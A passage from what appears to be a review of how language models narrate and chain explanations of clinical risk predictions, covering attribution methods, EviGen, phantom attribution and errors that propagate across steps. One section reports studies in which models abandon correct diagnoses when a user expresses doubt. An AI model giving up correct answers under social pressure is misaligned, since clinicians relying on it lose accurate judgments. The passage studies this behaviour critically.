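IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

Integrated Gradients scores also add up to f(x) − f(x′), but they can differ from SHAP's. Take a predictor f = a × b², where a and b measure how abnormal a patient's lactate and blood pressure are, from 0 to 1. For a patient with a = b = 1 and a reference of a = b = 0, SHAP gives each input ½, while Integrated Gradients gives lactate ⅓ and blood pressure ⅔. A narrator using SHAP would call the two equally important, while one using Integrated Gradients would put blood pressure first.

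Attribution methods also differ in how well they identify what a predictor uses. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, 2026) compared several methods on predictors trained on MIMIC data. They replaced the highest-scoring entries in a record with the patient's nearest other values and measured how much the prediction changed. For one predictor, the change was 0.060 with Integrated Gradients, 0.009 with a version of SHAP for time series and 0.002 with random scores. An explanation based on that version of SHAP would mostly cite entries with little effect on the prediction.

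### What goes into the prompt

*DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example of narration. Its predictor is a small neural network that identifies Alzheimer's disease from 28 values per person, including blood tests and genetic markers. It was right for 88 of 100 test patients. GPT-4o-mini receives the predicted probability and the five features with the largest Integrated Gradients scores, along with each feature's score, the patient's value and a reference range. It then writes a yes-or-no decision, a rationale and next steps, in one version for clinicians and another for patients.

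The predictor gave a probability of 0.83 for one carrier of a risk variant of the APOE gene. The patient had high triglycerides, low albumin, high creatinine and a poor diet. The language model combined these findings to explain the risk, and recommended managing the patient's blood fats and scanning the brain.

Three raters with clinical training reviewed 60 reports. By their ratings, 94.2% suggested useful next steps, but only 45% explicitly cited the key features and only 17.5% connected the evidence logically to the conclusion. One report for physicians gave age as its only reason, although other features had influenced the prediction more. Putting attribution scores in a prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the explanation uses them.

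The raters also agreed with every prediction. The predictor is right 88% of the time, so about seven of 60 randomly chosen reports would be expected to explain a wrong prediction. Either this sample contained unusually few errors or the raters accepted some of them.

### Adding keywords instead of scores

In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) put keywords into the prompt. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and trained a classifier to predict whether the hospital stay was longer than the median. A separate program picked keywords by their position in a network of neighboring words, without using the classifier or the outcome. The keywords therefore show which terms are central to the note but, unlike attribution scores, carry no information about what drove the prediction.

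With a limit of 512 tokens, the classifier scored higher on keywords (F1 0.767) than on the original text (0.665). But many summaries run to over 6,000 tokens, so the limit cut most of their text, while the keywords could come from anywhere in the note. Discharge summaries are also a poor basis for predicting length of stay, because doctors write them when the stay is over and may mention how long it lasted.

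Keywords also improved LIME. LIME deletes random words, which can turn a long note into nonsense, so Miok and colleagues restricted the deletions to keywords and medical terms. They then removed the highest-scoring words one by one and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means that the scores better identify the words that affect the classifier's output. With the restriction, the average area over 20 patients fell from 0.742 to 0.668.

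A 14-billion-parameter model wrote the free-text explanations from either the note alone or the note and its keywords. Three specialists compared ten pairs of explanations and gave an average score of 3.15 out of 5 to those written with keywords and 2.58 to the others. Most of the difference came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00 with keywords, while another slightly preferred the explanations written without them. The specialists read only short summaries of the explanations, written by another language model.

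The prompt printed in the paper omits the classifier's prediction and LIME scores, and has the language model reason about the patient as a urologist. The output may be clearer medical prose, but it doesn't explain the classifier and could even contradict its prediction about the length of the stay.

### Explaining a prediction without its scores

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, measured how well a language model identifies the factors behind another model's predictions. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 2,353 intensive care stays from the eICU database. The model predicted in-hospital deaths with a ROC-AUC of 0.855. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, then explained the prediction using the patient's data from the first 24 hours and the predicted risk,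 but no SHAP scores.

The researchers compared the factors in each explanation (set E) with the predictor's three highest-scoring SHAP features (set T), using the Jaccard overlap:

J = |E ∩ T| / |E ∪ T|

If an explanation names three factors and one is in the top three, the overlap is 1/5 = 0.2. The average was 0.171, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.075 to 0.279, and half of the explanations had no overlap. Only 14 patients had both an explanation and SHAP scores.

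Zhu and colleagues also tried a four-step agentic pipeline in which the same model interprets the data, applies clinical guidelines, considers alternative causes and writes the final explanation.

| Measure (14 patients) | Single prompt | Four-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with top SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
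| Use of specific patient values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The pipeline made far more use of guidelines, a difference too large to be due to chance. The drops in overlap with the SHAP features and in the number of explanations with the correct direction, from 13 to 11, could both be due to chance. Still, lower overlap would be unsurprising, since guidelines describe what doctors should consider rather than what XGBoost learned from this hospital data.

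The paper also credits the pipeline with preventing "outcome leakage". A search for words such as "survived" flagged one of the 38 single-prompt explanations and none from the pipeline. Neither prompt contained the outcome, so the flagged explanation can't have revealed it, and one case in 38 is too few to show a difference.

The study omits the most useful comparison, which is to give the same language model the SHAP scores and measure how much the overlap rises. Without the scores, the model had to infer what drove each prediction from the patient's data, and some of those factors may have been impossible to infer. Lactate was among the predictor's most influential features, yet its value was missing for 81.5% of the test patients. XGBoost can learn from the absence of a value as well as from the value itself, but the language model had no basis for inferring that a missing test raised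 or lowered the predicted risk.

### EviGen's three layers

In *EVIGEN* (2026), Li, Burre and colleagues supply the narrator with passages from the patient's notes and their attribution scores. Their three-layer system, EviGen, came out in September 2026.

The first layer makes the prediction. It splits the notes into passages of about 200 tokens and turns each passage and each diagnosis code into an embedding. EviGen then searches for passages using queries that are lists of numbers, whereas an ordinary search system would use a written question. The queries start out random, and training on the outcomes of past patients moves each one toward the kind of passage that improves the prediction.

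Not every query applies to every patient. If m is the average of a patient's embeddings, q is a query and η is a threshold learned in training, the system uses the query only when

cos(m, q) > η

The mortality model has eight queries, one of which is always on. An average patient activated about 3.5 of them, and two were never active for any test patient. Each active query retrieves up to four passages or codes and averages their embeddings xⱼ, giving more weight to those that match it best:

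c = Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · xᵢ)

A small neural network turns these averages into a probability. Integrated Gradients then gives each retrieved item a score, which is positive if the item raised the predicted risk and negative if the item lowered it.

In the second layer, a language model receives the probability and the highest-scoring items. For each item, it writes a summary, an exact quotation with the ID of the source note, a sentence or two of reasoning, and the attribution score. It then combines the items in a closing paragraph. The prompt requires the reasoning to match the sign of the score, so the model must present an item with a negative score as lowering the risk. An ordinary program checks that each quotation appears in the cited note.

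The third layer is a verifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that estimates whether each step of the explanation is correct. Li and colleagues trained it on explanations that GPT-4o-mini had deliberately corrupted, for instance by inventing a finding, altering a number, changing the sign of an attribution score or citing the wrong note. In one real example, the explanation mentioned "declining exercise tolerance", but the quotation covered only changes in weight. The verifier flagged this factor as a possible hallucination.

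### EviGen's predictions and record support

Li and colleagues tested EviGen on three tasks. One was to predict death within a year of a patient's last discharge, using MIMIC-IV discharge notes and diagnosis codes. The others were to predict later diagnoses of autism from children's records up to the age of 18 months, and of ADHD from records up to the age of three. The children's records averaged over 100,000 tokens, about seven times as many as the MIMIC-IV ones. These are the ROC-AUC scores:

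| Method | Mortality | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four general models, not trained on the task | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the latest 32,000 tokens | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on passages found by ordinary search | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.647 |
| IRIS, an earlier system that uses every query for every patient | 0.868 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

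The comparison with general models is uneven because only EviGen was trained on past patients' outcomes. EviGen still did better than other trained models on the children's long records, but a fine-tuned language model scored slightly higher on mortality.

The researchers applied 22 checks to each explanation, which had to pass all of them. For each of five factors, they checked that the cited note existed and contained the quotation, that the reasoning followed from the quotation, and that it added no further facts. Two more checks covered the closing paragraph. GPT-4o did the checks on reasoning. This standard is strict, since a model that passed each check 98% of the time would pass all 22 only about 64% of the time if its errors were independent.

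| Language model | Mortality: search | Mortality: EviGen | Autism: search | Autism: EviGen | ADHD: search | ADHD: EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 58.8% | 12.5% | 41.9% | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 56.3% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.2% | 52.5% | 46.0% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.0% | 64.6% | 55.8% | 68.3% | 68.7% | 60.8% |

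EviGen did better than ordinary search in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. A further experiment on the mortality data showed that much of the benefit came from giving the model an organized list of passages to quote from. Presenting the evidence passage by passage, each with its score, raised the pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. Choosing passages by attribution rather than by similarity to a written query added 3 to 12 points.

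Li and colleagues call these pass rates "faithfulness", which they define as support from the patient's record. The checks test whether the record supports the explanation and whether the reasoning follows from the quotations, but none of them involves the predictor. In this evaluation, explanations had to cite notes rather than diagnosis codes, because codes are too easy to quote. An explanation therefore had to leave out a code even if that code was the main influence on the prediction, and it could still pass every check.

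Another of their experiments is more relevant to faithfulness in the sense used here. When EviGen's predictor received only the five passages with the highest attribution scores, its ROC-AUC on mortality was 0.868, almost the same as its normal 0.871. With five passages chosen by ordinary search, its ROC-AUC was 0.661. The highest-scoring passages therefore contain nearly all the information the predictor needs to rank patients, although this doesn't show that each score is right for each patient.

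The verifier did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. On corrupted explanations, it separated good steps from bad ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.978. In a more realistic test, the verifier ranked ten explanations that Llama 3.1 70B had written for each of 300 patients. GPT-4o passed 42.3% of the lowest-ranked explanations and 54.1% of all the others. It passed only 56.7% of the top-ranked ones, so the verifier can pick out some of the worst explanations but is little help in finding the best.

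In a pilot, seven medical students rated three formats for the same 20 patients. EviGen averaged 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for an ordinary free-text explanation and 2.71 for the scored passages without a narrative. Six of the seven students preferred EviGen. These figures are averages of five category scores, one of which is based on a single question, although the paper describes them as averages across all questions. Weighting all 30 questions equally gives about 3.62 for EviGen and 3.59 for the ordinary explanation. The students had no access to the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so they rated only the presentation.

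### Explaining tests that nobody did

A predictor trained on scans, spinal fluid and genetic data also has to work for patients who haven't had those tests. Developers usually fill the gap with an average value, an estimate or a placeholder, and an attribution method can then assign a score to the substitute. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. The study, from October 2026, measures it as the missing tests' share of all attribution, ignoring signs:

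PAM = Σ_{k missing} |φₖ| / Σ_{all k} |φₖ|

Kamalov used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment who had undergone every test. The predictor estimated whether each person would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly data sources (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and APOE genotype), then restored them to see how the prediction changed.

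Across five ways of handling missing data, 12% to 23% of the attribution went to tests the predictor hadn't received. When all four tests were missing, the share was 28% to 45%. One method, which filled gaps with average values, appeared to eliminate the problem only because the SHAP reference was the same average. With a different reference, 18% of its attribution went to missing tests. In the earlier example, the ward code's attribution disappeared for the same reason when the reference patient also came from ward 7C.

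Phantom attribution, which Kamalov treats as unfaithful, can be faithful to the predictor. If the substitute for a missing PET scan changed the prediction, its score correctly describes the predictor. The predictor may also have learned that the absence of a test is informative, since doctors don't order tests at random. But a narrator is wrong to present the score as a finding about the patient, because the record contains no scan to support it.

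Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of these people. The models received the prediction, the SHAP scores and a list of the available data in four kinds of prompt. The first didn't mention that anything was missing, and the second named the missing tests. The third provided a template with a field for them, and the fourth added a program that checked the report's statements and returned any errors for correction. In this table, the open models are three versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

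| Prompt | Missing tests acknowledged: open models | Missing tests acknowledged: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Right about the value of a missing test: open models | Right about the value of a missing test: Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests not mentioned | 47.9% | 90.0% | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Missing tests named | 88.1% | 88.2% | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Template | 84.8% | 94.5% | 40.5% | 81.5% |
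| Template and checks | 83.6% | 95.2% | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests made the open models much more likely to acknowledge them. It also cut the share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%. But prompts that ask for missing data can lead models to report gaps that don't exist. When nothing was missing, 3% of the open models' reports still listed some data as unavailable. This never happened with the template, where the model could write "none".

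The last two columns concern statements such as "a PET scan would not change this assessment". Kamalov counted such a statement as right if restoring the test moved the predicted probability by less than 0.10, and the opposite statement as right if it moved the probability by at least that much. The open models predicted a change in 71% of these statements, but the assessment changed in only 26% of the cases. Always predicting no change would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the open models were, even with checks. For Claude's cases, it would have been right about 83% of the time, slightly more often than Claude was with the template alone.

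The narrators had no sound basis for these statements, because attribution scores for the available data don't show how a missing result would change the prediction. In some reports, they inferred that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its attribution was small, but that score belonged to the value substituted for the missing scan. The checking program fixed many of these errors by using the prediction made with the hidden result restored. A clinic doesn't have the missing result, so it would need to run the predictor on a range of possible results and report how often the prediction changed.

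The paper also reports that each additional unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds that a claim in the explanation cited a missing test as evidence. But one unit is the difference between none of the attribution being phantom and all of it, so a rise of 10 percentage points would increase the odds by only about 7%.

Kamalov's automatic checks also initially missed statements that got the direction of an available factor's effect wrong. A language model reviewed 50 reports and found a wrong direction or a wrong fact about the patient in 27, and a physician confirmed its findings. The rule-based program had found none. In a larger sample, 12% to 14% of the open models' statements about direction were wrong, depending on the prompt, and the checking program did not reduce this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got two of 4,228 such statements wrong.

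### What the scores leave to the narrator

The narrator is given only the prediction and a set of attribution scores. If the predictor used the ward code but the scores miss it, the explanation can name it only by luck. The explanation therefore can't be more faithful than the attribution method, and copying errors make it less faithful. Claude reported direction almost perfectly, which suggests that stronger models will make few copying errors. Their explanations would still include the attribution method's errors and anything the narrator adds.

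An attribution score has a sign and a size but doesn't contain a medical reason, so the narrator supplies one. In an EviGen example, the predictor gave a small positive score to a passage saying that a man's insulin was held and he received a sliding scale in hospital. The narrator wrote that this may indicate poor blood sugar control, and the verifier didn't flag the sentence. But hospitals often switch patients with diabetes to a sliding scale as a routine measure, and the predictor had learned only that such a passage is associated with a slightly higher risk.

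EviGen's prompt also covers evidence with no medical content. If a high-scoring passage is template text, such as a standard statement that staff checked the patient's understanding, the narrator must present it as a sign of engagement with healthcare. That may be a reasonable guess, but it makes a possible fault in the predictor sound like a clinical insight. A plain statement that the prediction depends partly on template text might be more useful to a doctor.

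The language model that writes an explanation can also interpret a feature differently from the model that made the prediction. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and their neural network classify people with Alzheimer's whose data included a negative value for a genetic effect. GPT-4o-mini tended to treat the negative sign as evidence against the disease and was right 39% of the time, compared with 89% for the network. If GPT-4o-mini were asked to explain the network's prediction, it could report the correct attribution score for this feature but add a reason that contradicts how the network used it.

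Readers are unlikely to notice this. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source. They had a model write explanations from two kinds of attribution, Integrated Gradients and their own method, which grouped entries into labeled clinical patterns. Four clinicians preferred the explanations from the new method for their reasoning and usefulness but rated the two sets almost equally for faithfulness. Without the labels, the new method no longer had a clear advantage. A simple control would be to give the model a different patient's scores and see whether clinicians rate the explanations lower, but none of these studies did this.

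Narration has one advantage over asking a language model to explain its own prediction. The predictor is usually small and gives the same output every time, so researchers can rerun it with little compute to test a stated reason. Suppose an explanation in the invented case reads "He came from ward 7C, which receives the sickest patients, and that puts him at high risk." Changing the ward code and rerunning the predictor would show whether the ward mattered. But the narrator added the clause about the sickest patients, and no rerun could show that the prediction was based on it.

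## How earlier outputs mislead later ones

Many systems produce an explanation in steps. They predict a label, gather evidence for it and then write the explanation, and each step has the earlier outputs in its context. This is chained generation. Suppose the label is right 85% of the time, the evidence is right 90% of the time when the label is right, and the explanation is right 90% of the time when both are. The chance that all three are right is

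0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

So the system gets about 31 cases in 100 at least partly wrong, although no single step fails more than 15% of the time. The label is wrong in 15 of those cases, the label is right but the evidence is wrong in 8 or 9, and only the explanation is wrong in about 8.

### A wrong label gets matching evidence

The 15 cases with a wrong label are the most worrying because the later steps tend to produce text that supports that label, which makes the errors harder to notice than random ones would be.

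Suppose a system chooses between two labels, labels 85 of 100 cases correctly, and gathers evidence without seeing its prediction. If the evidence points to the correct label 90% of the time, it contradicts, on average, 13.5 of the 15 wrong labels and 8.5 of the 85 right ones. The label is wrong in 61% of these disagreements (13.5 of 22), so a disagreement is a useful warning.

Now suppose the system sees the label first and finds evidence for it 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The evidence then contradicts, on average, 1.5 of the 15 wrong labels and 8.5 of the 85 right ones. When the evidence and label disagree, the label is wrong 15% of the time (1.5 of 10). This matches the error rate over all cases, so a disagreement no longer indicates that the label is more likely to be wrong.

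An early error can also be hard to find afterwards. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a corrupted chain of reasoning about a 10-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. The error is in step 2, but steps 3 and 4 make correct points about genetic susceptibility and immune cells. The error becomes obvious only in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic). One method for locating errors identified step 5 as the source. In *M3CoTBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical images, a model treated secondary features of an eye as the main evidence, concluded that the patient had angle-closure glaucoma and then chose the wrong treatment. Rationale-first fine-tuning fails similarly when the student model bases its label on its own unreliable rationale.

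An error in one reasoning step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in one step of reasoning that had led to a right answer, then had the model continue from there. The model then reached a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases and corrected the error in 26.9%. In the other 45.3%, it reached the right answer without correcting the error, so the explanation still contained a false step that the answer didn't depend on.

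### Risk estimates with and without the previous assessment

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed clinical test of this problem. Zeng and Zhang took 2,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, 1,000 who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 who didn't, matched by age, sex and care unit. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's chance of going on a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

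The model made each estimate in two ways. In one, it had only the patient's data. In the other, it also had its own previous assessment, which contained a risk estimate and the evidence for and against deterioration, and it had to keep or revise that assessment. Zeng and Zhang compared the two estimates with what happened to the patient. They then repeated the experiment on a second set of 2,000 patients, with the model predicting whether doctors would start a continuous infusion of drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors). These are the results for the main model, Qwen3-8B:

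| Effect of adding the previous assessment | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates compared | 4,580 | 4,444 |
| Error increased | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Error reduced | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Error unchanged | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Average change in estimated risk (percentage points) | +9.5 | +10.0 |
| Average change in error (percentage points) | +3.6 | +3.4 |

Each prompt already summarized the patient's measurements from the past 24 hours, so the previous assessment could add little information. Including it still changed about three quarters of the estimates, usually for the worse.

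However, the main model was barely better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC for ventilation of 0.545 without the previous assessment and 0.541 with it. Matching the patients made the task harder because age and care unit could no longer help predict the outcome, but a model this weak has little accuracy to lose. A better predictor might be more or less easily misled.

Some of the harm may also come from a general upward drift. Raising an estimate reduces the error for patients who go on a ventilator within 24 hours and increases it for everyone else. Probably more than half of the estimates are for the second group, since half are for patients who never needed a ventilator and some of the rest are for patients who needed one only later. A uniform 9.5-point rise would account for the whole increase in error if 69% of the estimates were for the second group. The previous assessment would still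 be the cause, but it would be making the model overestimate risk in general rather than repeat particular mistakes.

Zeng and Zhang ran the ventilation test on eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Adding the previous assessment increased the average error of all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Of the estimates whose error changed, 52.6% to 60.4% got worse, depending on the model. The main model was the worst affected on both measures, so its results are worse than is typical. Larger models were not reliably less affected. The share of estimates that got worse fell from 60.4% to 56.9% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, but rose from 56.5% to 57.7% between the smaller and larger versions of MedGemma, a medical model.

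### Changing only the earlier number

In ordinary use, a patient's condition and the model's previous assessment change together, so their effects are hard to separate. Zeng and Zhang therefore kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the risk in the previous assessment, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They left the assessment's written parts empty.

Raising the supplied number from 10% to 90% raised the main model's new estimate by 26.2 points on average, and by 24.5 points in the vasopressor test. The average error was 58.8 points when the number pointed the wrong way, such as 90% for a patient who didn't need a ventilator, and 32.6 points when it pointed the right way. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because only the number changed in the prompt, and the result doesn't depend on the model being a good predictor.

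A model may have good reason to raise its risk estimate after seeing a higher one. A doctor who was told that a colleague had put the risk at 90% might do the same, in case the colleague had noticed something. But if the earlier estimate came from the same model using the same data, the model is counting its own estimate twice.

When the old estimate changed, the new one moved by about a third as much. If that share stayed constant, an early mistake would fade. An estimate 40 points too high would raise the next three by about 13, 4 and 1 points. Errors in written statements may not fade this way. If one assessment includes a fever the patient never had and the next one repeats it, the claim is just as false and may look better established.

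New evidence still had a large effect. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the previous assessment fixed and changed the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation and oxygen supply. A strong worsening raised the estimate by 45.2 points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 25.6. The difference remained after they adjusted for how far each estimate could rise or fall, though it was slightly reversed for the smallest changes. This suggests a mistakenly high estimate is harder to correct than a mistakenly low one, although the improvements may have been weaker evidence. An oxygen saturation of 97% can fall by seven points but rise by only three, and slowing a breathing rate that is already normal doesn't improve the patient's condition.

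All of these results concern risk estimates. Zeng and Zhang didn't score the written evidence in the assessments, and the test of the earlier number included no written evidence. A model's explanations may be drawn toward its earlier explanations in the same way, but this is an inference.

### Similar effects in other tests

Research outside medicine makes the inference more plausible. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set a model's answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. In all 22 open models tested, changing the first answer from "Yes" to "No" shifted the second.

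Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave models a wrong solution to a problem and had them check it before writing their own. On hard questions from four mathematics contests, GPT-OSS-20B lost 27 to 38 points of accuracy compared with solving the problem from scratch. Stronger models also lost accuracy, but much less, with GPT-5 dropping at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro at most 4. In a number puzzle, solutions written after seeing a wrong one were also closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch. The wrong solutions came from a few strong open models, so often the model being tested had not written the one it was shown.

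The most dramatic clinical result is less convincing. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) split exam cases into stages, such as the patient's history, the physical examination and the laboratory results, and had the model name the suspected disorders at each one. When the prompt contained doctors' diagnoses from the earlier stages, o3-mini's F1 was 0.72. When it contained the model's own earlier diagnoses, F1 fell to 0.10, and the model did not recover in any of the 275 cases it had got wrong.

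But most of that drop can't come from earlier errors. F1 was already 0.14 instead of 0.66 at the first scored stage, where neither version has an earlier diagnosis. In a separate test on 75 cases, Choi and colleagues replaced the previous diagnosis with one that was unrelated, too broad or too specific, and o3-mini's F1 fell by no more than 0.05. Something else about the setup, perhaps the prompt format, probably caused the drop.

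### Reversing when challenged

Models can also give up an earlier answer too easily. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) tested this using predictions of in-hospital death for patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the database. Language models explained each risk prediction and stated whether they agreed with it, and the researchers then expressed doubt. Models trained to follow instructions often reversed their stance. Reasoning models were more stable but still changed sides.

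A question like "Are you sure?" contains no new evidence about the patient, so *Certainty robustness* (2026) treats a switch away from a correct answer as instability or undue deference to the user. A switch away from a wrong answer would be welcome, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues found in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* that some of the nine leading models they tested abandoned correct diagnoses under growing pressure. These included models that were initially good at diagnosis.

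Reversals are especially odd when the model is explaining another system's prediction. If that system relied on the ward code, a doctor's later doubt doesn't change that. A faithful explanation should stay the same, even if the model now assesses the prediction as wrong.

The pilot also found that the models relied heavily on the supplied prediction rather than on the patient's actual outcome, and it concludes that this makes explanations less faithful. Whether it does depends on what the explanation is for. If the model's job is to explain the predictor, it should follow the prediction even when the prediction is wrong, and the explanation is unfaithful only if it gives the wrong reasons for that prediction. But the finding does mean that a model's agreement isn't a second opinion. A doctor who reads "I agree that this patient is at high risk" may think two systems reached this conclusion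 independently, when one mostly followed the other.

Together with Zeng and Zhang's results, this suggests that, without new evidence, models can keep an earlier output if nobody questions it and drop it if somebody does.

### Citing the right sentence and misjudging it

Chains can also fail when the earlier output is correct. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence. One note contains a planted error, such as the wrong bacterium, and the other is correct. Given one note at a time, a model quoted its evidence, gave an analysis and a level of confidence, and then decided whether the note contained an error.

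Flipping a coin for each note would classify both notes in a pair correctly 25% of the time. Of 15 open models, 13 averaged below that across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Most of them flagged too many notes as containing errors. Gemma 3 4B flagged 94% of the notes with errors but also 93% of the correct ones. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model tested, classified both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs on one English test set, where the best open model reached 24.3%.

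Zhang and Beheshti then examined the pairs from that test set in which a model had called both notes wrong. In 70% of them, the model had quoted the sentence with the planted error, compared with the 12.6% expected from picking a sentence at random. They conclude that models can find the relevant text but not judge it. However, the 70% covers only the notes that contained an error, which the model was right to call wrong. Their conclusion is better supported by the 38% of pairs in which the model quoted the relevant sentence in both notes and still called the correct note wrong.

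Even then, a model that says almost every note is wrong may have reached its verdict without using the quotation, rather than by misjudging the sentence. Either way, a genuine and relevant quotation isn't enough reason to trust the conclusion that follows it. In the opening example, the explanation is right 90% of the time when the label and evidence are right, but researchers have to measure this rate for each system.

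### Predicting afresh

The simplest remedy is to leave earlier outputs out of the prompt. In Zeng and Zhang's study, estimates made without them ranked patients slightly better for ventilation and slightly worse for vasopressors (a ROC-AUC of 0.574 instead of 0.582), and had a lower average error for both. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B got worse as it repeatedly revised its own solution, but improved when it solved the problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer. This second method requires several runs of the model for each answer.

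Starting afresh doesn't help if the model's earlier questions have already influenced what information is available. In *CLIMB* (2026), a model plays a doctor who questions a patient with several conditions. *CLIMB* used a separate model call to judge the transcript without seeing the doctor's hypotheses. In some consultations, the patient had two equally severe conditions and opened with a complaint caused by one of them. The evidence favored that condition by 8 points at the start and by 16 points when the doctor stopped asking. The uncertainty is large, and the interval for the second figure is 2 to 29 points. If the effect is real, a fresh prediction from the transcript would inherit the bias, because the doctor's questions had brought out more evidence for one condition than for the other.

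In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the model from committing to a diagnosis early by asking for one only after it had most of the information. This raised the accuracy of the model's first answer by up to 62.6%. But a triage nurse may need an answer before the information is complete.

Hiding a model's earlier answers from it removes one source of error, but doesn't ensure that it uses new evidence. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models assign a triage level at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. The models saw the conversation so far, but not their earlier answers. Their accuracy hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint. Two of the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns.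 Yet in the four models where it could be measured, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on.

Some intermediate outputs can improve later answers. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in the voices of patients who talked about money, work, family or tradition. Eleven open models were 9.8 points less accurate on these versions than on a clinical retelling. When each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from the rewrite alone, the gap fell to 4.7 points and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points.

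Rewriting reduced support from the record because the rewrites sometimes added plausible details that the patient hadn't mentioned. The answering step didn't have the original account, so it couldn't detect these additions. Filling in a fixed form instead of writing prose closed the gap about as well, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with rewriting.

An explanation step needs the prediction it has to explain. But the system can gather evidence before it is given the prediction, as in the two-label example, and flag any disagreement between the two for a doctor. This requires an extra call to the model and will also flag some correct predictions.

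### Warning the model

Instructions take less effort but don't work well. Zeng and Zhang tried two with Qwen3-8B. One told the model to assess the current data before looking at its previous assessment, and the other warned that the previous assessment might be wrong or outdated. Each reduced the pull toward the earlier estimate by less than 1.5 points. The first didn't significantly change the average error. The warning, which didn't indicate whether the new estimate should be higher or lower, increased the average error by 0.39 points and the share of estimates that were worse than fresh ones by about 4 points.

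Cheng and colleagues went further and told models outright that the solution in the prompt was wrong. Accuracy still fell on most tasks.

Another option is to have a second model argue against the diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a study in which this raised accuracy from 0% to 76% on difficult cases. A starting accuracy of 0% suggests that every case began with a wrong diagnosis, so changing the diagnosis could not lower accuracy. The method might also lead a model to abandon correct diagnoses, as happens when users express doubt. A verifier like EviGen's could check each step before the next one uses it, but that verifier was much better at finding planted errors than natural ones.

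Developers can intervene inside an open model. Armstrong found that an earlier "Yes" or "No" leaves a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern removed at least 86% of the effect on later answers in the instruction-trained models, with little harm to general language ability in 18 of 19. In two models, suppression also shifted answers to questions asked on their own. Nobody has shown that the method works for paragraphs of clinical reasoning.

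### Accepting only revisions that new evidence supports

Zeng and Zhang's own remedy is the Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). It makes one estimate without the previous assessment (P_fresh) and one with it (P_context), then checks whether the patient's measurements have changed in a direction that supports the difference. It uses seven respiratory measurements, such as oxygen saturation, breathing rate and blood acidity. Each counts only if it has changed by more than a set amount, for example 2 percentage points for oxygen saturation. The score is

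C = measurements that got worse − measurements that improved

For a chosen threshold k, the final estimate is

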